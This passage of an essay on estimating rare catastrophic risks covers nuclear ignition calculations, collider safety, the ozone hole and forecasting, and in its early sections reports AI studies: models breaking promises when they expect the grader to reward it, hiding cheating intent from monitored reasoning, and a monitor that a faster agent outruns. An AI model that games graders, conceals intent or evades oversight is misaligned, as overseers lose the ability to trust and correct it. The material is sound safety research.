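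Critics expect such slips because a system would probably have bad goals before it became good at hiding them, so developers would see clumsy attempts to hide them in weaker models. Bostrom's defenders answer that developers would train those attempts away, which could make the next system either safer or better at concealment. The early slips are a useful warning only if developers look for their cause instead of just training them away.

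Another objection is that the argument assumes a stable goal that extends beyond the task at hand. Training may instead produce a collection of habits, with no plan that could wait for an opportunity. That would make a deliberate turn less likely, but habits can also depend on conditions. A model that has learned to do whatever earns a high score might behave well where it predicts that honesty will score well, and badly elsewhere.

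Bostrom's argument leaves out methods that rely on more than a model's outward behaviour. Developers can also examine the model's internal activity, or change what it treats as true and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Reward-seeking during training

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In reinforcement learning, rewards usually come from an automated grader. A reward-seeking model does what it expects the grader to reward, even when its users or developers want something else. When the grader rewards what users and developers both want, this model behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions.

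To separate them, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete the task.

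Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. A late version broke a promise 87 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 percent after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In a broader test of coding style, the influence of the grader's preferences also rose across four stages of training, while the way the models handled conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

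The late version broke its promise about 87 percent of the time even without the documents, so an ordinary test would have caught it. The 9 percent figure is more worrying because a company that saw only this result might conclude that the model had become fairly honest. Measuring the gap shows that the model's honesty depends on what it expects the grader to reward.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could track this gap during training as an early warning. The evidence so far comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the increase was weaker or uncertain on some tasks. A small gap also would not show that a model is safe, because the invented documents may not have changed what it treats as true, or a more capable model may have recognised the procedure.

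Apollo Research has since studied why training might favour such behaviour. Its *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Training in more environments can help a rare general strategy overtake a more common habit that works in only one. Suppose training has 1,000 steps, split evenly across environments, and a strategy becomes 1 percent more common at each step where it earns reward. The general strategy gains at every step, while the habit gains only in its own environment. If the general strategy starts out 10,000 times rarer than the habit, it is still 69 times rarer after training in two environments, but almost twice as common as the habit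 after training in 100. *Physics of RL* found a similar threshold in a toy model, where enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even if it started out very rare.

Developers could not tell from training scores when a model had crossed this boundary, because both strategies earn reward. Training on more varied tasks, the usual fix for a narrow unwanted behaviour, could strengthen reward-seeking. Developers would therefore need to repeat tests like Højmark's whenever they substantially widened the range of training tasks. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research gave a related reason for putting less emphasis on testing current models: the results "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

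### When training removes the warning

Many warning systems rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, found that training can make this reasoning less informative. When they penalised a model for writing about cheating on its tasks, it learned to leave its intent out of the reasoning and still cheated at a significant rate.

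Anyone who counted only the cheating the model wrote about would have seen an improvement. When a warning sign becomes less common, this is therefore much weaker evidence of safety if training has acted on the sign itself. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong training pressure directly on written reasoning. The same problem could affect OpenAI's forecasts, because Williams and colleagues note that detecting deceptive behaviour often depends on reasoning that openly reveals a model's intent.

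### Interactions between systems

Rare failures that occur independently are spread over time and between users. But a company may run millions of copies of the same model, and if a news event or software update creates the condition that triggers a rare behaviour, many copies can show that behaviour at once.

Different systems can also combine to cause a failure that none of them would cause alone. The biologist Michael Eisen documented a simple case in 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon used automatic pricing for a textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, so each round of updates multiplied the prices by about 1.27. On 8 April the higher price was $2.2 million, and ten days later it was $23.7 million.

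Either program would have settled on a price after one update if its competitor's price had stayed fixed. Prices could run away only if both programs were responding to each other and the product of their two multipliers exceeded 1, much as an outbreak grows only if its reproduction number, R, exceeds 1. These programs were far simpler than AI agents, whose responses to one another cannot be described by a single multiplier. Testing every pair of 1,000 different agents would take 499,500 tests and would still miss failures that need three or more agents.

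## Ruling out a catastrophe by calculation

Physicists had to rely on calculation to determine whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because any test would have risked the disaster itself. Developers, by contrast, can test an AI system many times before they release it.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley on the planned American atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Hans Bethe thought this very unlikely, but Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, an expert on how hot gases lose energy as radiation. They concluded that they needed more experiments. According to Inside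 Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton later said it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. When the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report in 1946. A reaction can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. They defined a safety factor:

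S = energy lost per second / energy released per second

The reaction dies out as long as S stays above 1. For each nitrogen nucleus, the energy released per second is

½ n⟨σv⟩Q

where

- n is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, about 4 × 10¹⁹;
- σ is the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another;
- v is their relative speed, and the angle brackets denote an average over all collisions;
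- Q is the energy that each fusion releases.

The factor of one half is there because each fusion uses two nuclei. Konopinski and his colleagues did not know σ, so they used the full geometric size of the nuclei, as if every collision led to fusion. In one version they did this even for slow nuclei, which electric repulsion normally keeps apart. They set Q at 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the value for the most favourable outcome, and assumed that all of this energy stayed where the fusion happened.

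The losses occur when fast nuclei heat the electrons around them and the electrons emit X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. Physicists also measure temperature in MeV, and 10 MeV is more than 100 billion degrees. At that temperature, the formula gives about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes the report's statement that the safety factor falls as the temperature rises, to only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV.

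The factor of 1.6 is a thin margin, but it applies at temperatures tens of thousands of times higher than the few million degrees to which nuclear explosions heat the air. The hot region would also have to be large, because fast particles would escape from a small one before they could heat it. In the report's example, a sphere of air 57 metres in radius, heating just the nuclei to 10 MeV would take roughly 23,000 megatons, about 460 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. In a still larger fireball, the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off more of their energy, which would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

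Even so, the report concluded only that a spreading reaction was unlikely. It left open a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. It called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller was less cautious in public, crediting Konopinski in Time's *The Work of Many Men* with proving that such a reaction "could not spread under any circumstances".

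Later experiments strengthened the argument by showing that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than was assumed in the 1946 report. They used a cyclotron that began operating at Oak Ridge in 1952 and was built to measure fusion between heavier nuclei. Alexander Zucker, who worked on the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered.

There was a similar worry about the oceans before the underwater bomb test of 1946, because water is about a thousand times denser than air. Wiescher explains that the most likely reaction there, between hydrogen and oxygen, releases little energy and rarely happens. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting an ocean would take a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about 20 times its normal concentration of deuterium, a heavy form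 of hydrogen. Their result shows both that no existing bomb crosses this threshold and how far away the threshold is.

The 1946 calculation left out a reaction. Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, and that nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s. This reaction posed no risk of ignition. The calculation's conclusion held without a complete list of reactions because its inputs were deliberately pessimistic and bombs produce temperatures far below those needed to ignite the atmosphere.

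### What went wrong at Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. The usual explanation is that they overlooked a reaction. About 40 percent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7, which the designers supposedly treated as inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7, producing tritium, which fuses easily, and another neutron, which can cause further reactions. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of particle colliders, repeats this account and raises the question of whether a collider's safety calculations could be flawed in the same way.

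The lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, recalculated the explosion with modern Los Alamos codes and found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes. The explanation was plausible because new analysis raised the estimated rate at which lithium-7 produces tritium more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure, but they say the real cause may never be fully understood. Their article does not include the calculations, so outside readers cannot check them.

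Whatever the cause, the error probably affected more than one bomb. *The Black Hole Case* reports that the next test, Castle Romeo, yielded 11 megatons, three times the prediction.

The Bravo prediction was a best estimate, which could be too high or too low, whereas the ignition calculation was a bound, with each uncertain input set to exaggerate the danger. The Bravo scientists had also calculated an upper bound on the yield, and the actual yield did not exceed it. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013), reports that the designers sent the task force a maximum possible yield 11 days before the test, and that planners thought this maximum could be as large as 15 megatons. The task force used maximum yields to protect people and the most probable yields to protect equipment. William Ogle, who led its scientific group, assumed an even higher maximum when deciding how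 far away aircraft had to stay.

Although the limit on the yield was correct, radioactive fallout overexposed about 665 islanders, and a crew member of a Japanese fishing boat died. At a briefing the night before, the task force had considered a weak wind at 10,000 feet blowing towards the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and concluded that no fallout should reach the atoll. The fallout came instead from the main part of the cloud, which had risen above the tropopause. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of similar height and width.

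### Collisions that nature has already made

Particle colliders raised a similar question half a century later. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three feared disasters. A collision might create a bubble of "true vacuum", a lower-energy state of empty space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. It might produce a clump of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might create a black hole that slowly consumes the Earth.

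Physicists could not rule out these catastrophes by listing reactions, because colliders exist to explore physics that nobody fully understands. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees used evidence from nature instead. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many of them with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, astronomers should see the results. This argument covers even mechanisms that nobody has imagined, just as the long survival of *Homo sapiens* is evidence that natural extinction risk is low, whatever its source. But it works only if the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones.

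A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision produces flies on at high speed and may pass through the Earth without interacting. But in a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products can be slow enough to stay in the Earth. A 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any dangerous strange matter they produced would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up in newly forming stars, which it would destroy. From the observed rate of stellar explosions, the analysis put the chance of RHIC producing such matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

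In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the cosmic-ray argument has the same survivor bias as the argument from humanity's long history, since only people whose planet has survived can make it. To correct for this bias, they used the date the Earth formed. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, since few later ones would have lasted long enough for observers to evolve. The Earth formed fairly late, from which they calculated that the risk from accelerators is less than 1 in a trillion per year.

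Distant stars provide another answer for disasters that stay local. Human observers depend on the survival of the Earth and the Sun, but not of any particular white dwarf or neutron star. These stars are also dense enough to stop fast particles that would pass through the Earth. This answer does not work for a bubble of true vacuum, because one that had reached the Earth would have left nobody to observe the stars.

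In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used dense stars in a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which has three layers:

1. Several physical theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge. Matter would then slow the ones that cosmic rays create, and the Earth would already have captured many of them.
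3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than its natural lifetime or destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars much faster than astronomers observe.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but they gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

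### The chance that the argument is wrong

A figure such as 10⁻⁴⁰ is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues separate this from the probability of disaster itself. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a disaster would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it were. Then

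P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the original estimate to one in a trillion would barely change the total. The figure of one in 16 trillion for an extinction-level war has the same weakness.

Ord and colleagues base the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw partly on retractions of scientific papers. One statistical model of the biomedical literature suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, but physics may have fewer errors than medicine. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. The 1999 analysis for RHIC has about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of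 an error somewhere in the analysis would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times its estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three places where an argument can fail: the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed at the level of theory, because the physics of the time did not include radioactive heating. A calculation error led NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The paper's main example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, for which it gives the lithium-7 explanation that Bates and Chadwick now reject. Their correction supports the paper's broader point, since it suggests that experts can repeat a wrong explanation for decades.

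### How much the last term can tell us

The obvious criticism is that P(X|not A) is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it for the LHC. The final estimate depends heavily on this value, as the table shows by varying it while keeping the same report and the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
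|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues ask how low the chance of disaster would have to be, if the safety argument were flawed, for the LHC's overall risk to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the overall risk must be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They consider it overconfident to assume such a low value without a substantive argument.

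They are right to ask for a reason, but a flaw in a safety argument only returns us to what we would believe without that argument, and is not evidence of danger. For the LHC to destroy the Earth with a black hole, it would have to create one that was stable, lost its charge and grew quickly. If each of these four steps had a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, the total would be 1 in 10,000, which meets the limit. These numbers are guesses too, but people can debate them one at a time. Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate of the risk was still tiny after they corrected the flaw they found, which shows that a conclusion can hold even when an argument for it is flawed.

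*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger accident with the risks of AI, answers that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable in risk management, because doing nothing is also a choice. That justifies using a guess, but not reporting the result as a measurement. In the example above, "somewhere between one in a billion and one in 10,000, depending mostly on what happens if we are wrong" would be more honest than "one in a million".

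Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil is no more likely to end the world than holding it, so the two risks cancel out. The formula therefore matters most when someone can describe a mechanism but the argument against it gives a very small probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes a related point about AI, where the probabilities people claim are much larger.

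### What independent arguments add

A second argument can reduce the chance that every argument for safety is flawed. If three arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. But suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that they share a mistake, such as a wrong theory of gravity. The chance that all three are flawed is then about 1 in 10,000, and adding a fourth argument with the same weakness would hardly change it.

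The three layers of the LHC analysis are partly independent. The first relies on theories of how black holes evaporate, while the third assumes they do not evaporate and relies on the observed ages of stars. But the third still depends on a model of how fast a black hole would grow inside a star, and the same two physicists wrote all three layers.

The case against atmospheric ignition became stronger in a similar way. Zucker measured a cross section that had previously been assumed, which could have exposed an error that repeating the 1946 calculation would have missed. Weaver and Wood reanalysed the problem three decades later. For Castle Bravo, the agreement between Los Alamos and Livermore makes a programming error less likely, but it would not reveal a mistake in any nuclear data that both laboratories used.

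## Searching for mechanisms nobody has modelled

Forecasts for the ozone layer in the early 1980s left out some reactions, and they were badly wrong, whereas the ignition calculation of 1946 had left out a reaction and still reached the right conclusion. Chemists had suspected since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in fridges and spray cans, could release ozone-destroying chlorine in the stratosphere. Susan Solomon recalls in *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole* (2019) that the best models predicted a loss of only 2 to 4 percent of the ozone layer by the end of the twenty-first century if CFC production stayed constant. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that springtime ozone over the Halley research station in Antarctica had already fallen by about a third. They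 noted that researchers often accepted models of the air at 30° north as estimates for the whole world.

### The chemistry that the ozone models lacked

Most chlorine in the stratosphere sits in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not react with ozone. The models included only reactions between gases, which release little chlorine from these compounds. Douglass, Newman and Solomon (2014), in *The Antarctic ozone hole*, describe what happens over Antarctica instead. In winter, strong winds around the pole isolate the air inside, and it cools below about −80°C. Clouds then form even though the stratosphere is extremely dry, and on their particles the two compounds react and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which start a cycle:

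- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (twice)
- ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
- Cl₂O₂ + light → 2Cl + O₂

Each round turns two ozone molecules into three oxygen molecules and frees both chlorine atoms to destroy more ozone. The cycle in the older models needs ultraviolet light, which hardly reaches the lower stratosphere when the sun is so low, but this one runs on visible light. Because two ClO molecules have to collide, doubling the amount of ClO roughly quadruples the rate. By early October, this cycle and a related one involving bromine have destroyed nearly all the ozone between 16 and 20 km.

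The Arctic has about as much chlorine as the Antarctic, but its winters are warmer and the clouds are rarer, so it loses much less ozone. The temperature at which the clouds form is therefore a threshold, and a model could match every measurement from the middle latitudes without including what happens below it. Antarctic expeditions had already reported the clouds around the beginning of the twentieth century.

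Farman and his colleagues correctly blamed chlorine and the cold, but the reactions they proposed were wrong. Two rival theories attributed the ozone loss to rising air that carried little ozone and to the solar cycle. In 1986, *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, proposed that the reactions took place on cloud particles. That year, instruments at the American McMurdo station found about 100 times as much chlorine monoxide (ClO) as elsewhere. In 1987, an aircraft flying south from Chile measured a steep rise in ClO where ozone fell, which settled the question. While these flights were under way, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that eventually phased out CFCs.

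### Why the satellite data came second

Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on NASA's satellite ozone data, describe in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) how a computer program handled the low readings over Antarctica. The program compared each measurement with 21 standard ozone profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units (100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure). It could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them. When the team processed the October 1983 data in June 1984, they noticed the many flags over Antarctica within hours. Their account differs from a popular story that the satellites had recorded the ozone hole for years but the program threw the data away.

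The NASA team then looked for a ground measurement to check the satellite's ozone readings against. The South Pole station had reported normal values of about 300 Dobson units for the same month, nearly twice the satellite's figure, but those values were wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. Halley's readings were correct, but the station did not send them to the international archive that the team used. Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, had written to NASA about the low values in October 1983, but his letter went to a centre that did not run the satellites. New South Pole data confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984, and the team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before Farman's paper appeared.

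The details support Gavin Schmidt's conclusion in *What did NASA know?* (2017) that poor communication caused the delay, rather than too much trust in algorithms. The flag was reasonable, but any program that sets aside unusual data should report how much it has set aside and where.

Measurements revealed the ozone hole, which the old models had missed and would have missed however many more times they were run. But the measurements did so only after the mechanism had started. Ozone over Halley began to fall in the late 1970s, several springs before anyone published the loss. That delay was tolerable because the hole deepened gradually and closes each year. With a nuclear war, observers would not see several smaller versions of the same event first.

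### Rare-event simulation

Some dangerous paths are already present in a model but are too unlikely to appear in an ordinary set of runs. To estimate a probability of one in a million to within about 23 percent, a researcher would need about 18.5 million independent runs. Rare-event simulation reduces this number by splitting the path into stages, the approach that Parulekar and Liu used on small language models. Suppose a collapse has six stages, each with a probability of 0.1 once the system has reached the one before. The researcher starts 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 or so that reach the first stage, makes slightly altered copies of them until there are 1,000 again, and continues. The product of the six shares is the estimate. If m is the number of stages, p the probability of each and N the number of runs per stage, the typical relative error is

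√(m(1 − p)/(pN))

which is again about 23 percent, but from 6,000 partial runs. In practice the error is larger, because many copies descend from the same few runs and resemble one another. *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models* (2017), which introduced such an algorithm to climate modelling, reports savings of a hundred to a thousand times.

*Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) applies a version of this method to the Atlantic overturning circulation. The method needs a model with some randomness and a score that measures how close each run has come to a collapse. The algorithm repeatedly discards the runs with the lowest scores and replaces them with copies of better ones, which it simulates again until they collapse or time runs out. It produces the probability of a collapse beginning before a given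 date and a set of simulated collapses that researchers can examine for common causes.

A poorly chosen score can make the algorithm miss a path to collapse. Suppose the circulation can collapse either through a sudden surge of meltwater or through a slow build-up of fresh water during which the current stays strong. If the score measures only the strength of the current, the algorithm will discard most runs on the slow path before they reach collapse. The estimate would still be correct on average over many repetitions, but a single attempt would usually miss the slow path and give too low a probability.

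Sudden events cause a different problem because they leave the copied runs no time to diverge. *Bringing statistics to storylines* (2024) tested the method on short bursts of energy in a simple model of the atmosphere. At first the method produced neither larger nor more varied extremes, because a run's score rose only when the burst had almost arrived. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) solves this by making the copies earlier, before the event is visible. How much earlier depends on how fast small differences grow in the model, so no single setting works for every kind of extreme.

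Even with a perfect score, a rare-event search can't find a mechanism that the model leaves out. The ozone models of 1983 could have produced unusual winds and temperatures, but they included no reactions on cloud particles for those conditions to trigger. Similarly, a search of a fire model with dry air couldn't find smoke lofted by condensing water. Methods for estimating rare outputs of language models have the same limit, because they search only the inputs and conditions that the researcher specifies.

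### Tracing a harm from its start to the last survivors

Researchers can also look for missing mechanisms without a simulation, by working through a fixed set of questions. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, propose three for any risk of extinction: how it starts causing damage, how it reaches a global scale, and how it reaches everyone. Each question has a matching defence. People can prevent the harm, respond before it spreads worldwide, or be resilient enough for some to survive a global catastrophe. The probability of extinction is then

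P(start) × P(global, if it starts) × P(everyone, if global)

With invented values of 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, this gives 1 in 10,000, and halving any one value halves the result. The last two values must apply to events that have already got past the earlier defences. For example, recovery from ordinary famines may be a poor guide to recovery once world trade has stopped.

The questions are useful because a missing answer is easy to see. For nuclear war, the research on fires and soot addresses the first two. Even in the famine estimate for 150 Tg of soot, a fifth of the population still has food after two years, so the third question has no answer yet. Extinction may still be possible, but an analyst who assigns it a probability should say what would kill the remaining fifth. The method works less well when analysts lack the relevant knowledge. In 1983, a chemist could have asked how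 ozone loss might become severe without thinking of ice clouds.

### Looking for controls that fail together

Older safety methods, such as fault trees, start from an accident and trace it back to parts that broke. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed from Leveson's work on accidents in complex systems, starts from the controls that are supposed to keep the system safe. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps:

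1. List the losses to avoid, the conditions that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system under study.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which actions they can take, and what feedback they receive.
3. For each action, ask when it would be dangerous to take it, leave it out, take it at the wrong time or continue it for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out what could cause each dangerous action, such as missing feedback or a mistaken picture of the system, and write safety requirements that would prevent it.

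*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and image generators. The basic steps carried over to AI, but the analysts had to adapt them because some models are opaque and have uncertain abilities.

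*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. The company is based on published safety policies, regulations and research. One finding concerns a monitor that catches every problem, but only after 30 minutes. It can stop an agent that needs two hours to make a damaging, irreversible change, but it is always too late if the agent becomes more than four times as fast. As the agent steadily gets faster, it therefore crosses a threshold at which oversight stops working, even though no part of the monitor has broken.

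Carlucci and colleagues also found that, in their published policies, companies name someone who can temporarily expand the agent's use but nobody who can reduce it. Reviewers check each code change, but the companies do not say who checks whether many small, acceptable changes have together weakened security. Carlucci and colleagues stress that these are gaps in what companies publish and that the controls may exist internally.

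STPA lists dangerous situations but does not estimate their probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues consider this appropriate for loss of control over AI, because no such catastrophe has occurred and there is no agreed way to split the path to one into steps with measurable probabilities. They acknowledge that different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Having a second team do the analysis separately would be an inexpensive way to check the first team's work.

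### What a forecasting tournament could measure

When neither records nor models give a probability, researchers often ask experts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Participants explained and debated their forecasts, and could then revise them. The median specialist gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 and 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the discussion barely changed either group's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

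The organisers have since scored 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Specialists had given AI an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters had given it 2.3 percent. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. For 2024, specialists expected 0.60 million tonnes and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

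On the four AI benchmarks, specialists gave the actual outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, they would together favour the specialists' forecasts by a factor of about 65. But the same rapid progress caused all four, so the real factor is much smaller. The outcomes are also evidence about the speed of AI progress, not about what happens afterwards. Across the whole tournament, the institute found no clear link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk.

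Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. The institute attributes this partly to questions about slow trends and unlikely events that did not occur. For a hazard with a threshold, the same rule would score almost perfectly until the threshold was crossed, so a few years of good scores can't show who judges thresholds well. Experts are more useful for estimating quantities within a mechanism already described, such as the amount of fuel in a city or the chance that importers would lose two suppliers at once. They can allow for unknown mechanisms in their estimates but can't identify them.

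### Giving rival models the same inputs

Models of the smoke from burning cities disagree partly because they use different values for fuel, wind and humidity. The National Academies want US agencies to organise a series of model comparison projects in which several teams simulate the same cases. The series would run from war scenarios through fires, smoke and climate to harvests and communities. Each project would find the range of its results, and the next would use fixed inputs that cover that range. This would keep uncertainty from earlier stages separate from uncertainty in the stage under study.

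Two teams can test whether their models differ in physics by swapping inputs. Suppose model A, run with dry air and little fuel, puts 6 percent of the soot into the stratosphere, and model B, run with humid air and plenty of fuel, puts 60 percent there. If A gives 55 percent with B's inputs and B gives 8 percent with A's, the models' physics is consistent and the teams should measure fuel and humidity. If A gives 10 percent and B gives 50, the difference comes from the models themselves, and the teams need to compare how each one treats mixing, condensation and rain. The Rutgers and Los Alamos groups made an informal comparison of this kind when both simulated 5 Tg of soot at a similar height.

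Models can agree and still all omit the same process. The Academies note that past studies found little difference between a war in summer and one in winter, but that those studies did not consider how rain removes smoke or how fires ignite. A comparison of ozone models in 1983 would likewise have shown reassuring agreement about Antarctica. The Academies also recommend varying the properties of the smoke, but this tests only the properties that a model includes.

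But fixed inputs remove the feedbacks between stages, such as the effect of rain-cooled air on a fire. The comparison would miss any threshold that depends on such a feedback, so some teams should also run the stages together. The Academies do not rank their long list of projects. The evidence about smoke suggests that fuel surveys and simulations of full firestorms in humid air should come first, because they could show whether the later stages matter.

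### Thresholds in government and AI risk assessments

RAND, an American research organisation, published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in 2024 in response to the 2022 Act. It covers supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden and severe climate change, and AI. For several of these hazards, the threshold is a fact about the world rather than a choice, such as how much warming would stop an ocean current. An assessor can only estimate it and give a range.

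AI companies choose the thresholds in their safety policies. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that these policies generally test for dangerous capabilities, and traces how such a capability could lead to an event and then to harm. A capability test covers only the first part of that path. It can show that a model would help someone make a pathogen, but not whether the resulting outbreak would sustain itself.

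Chin considers traditional risk management suitable for linear paths, and suggests System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for non-linear ones, which have feedbacks and cascades. He classes the misuse of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as linear. This fits a chemical attack, which harms only the people the chemical reaches. But if a released virus has a reproduction number above 1, most of the deaths come from people infecting one another after the attack. This is a feedback, so biological weapons belong in the non-linear class.

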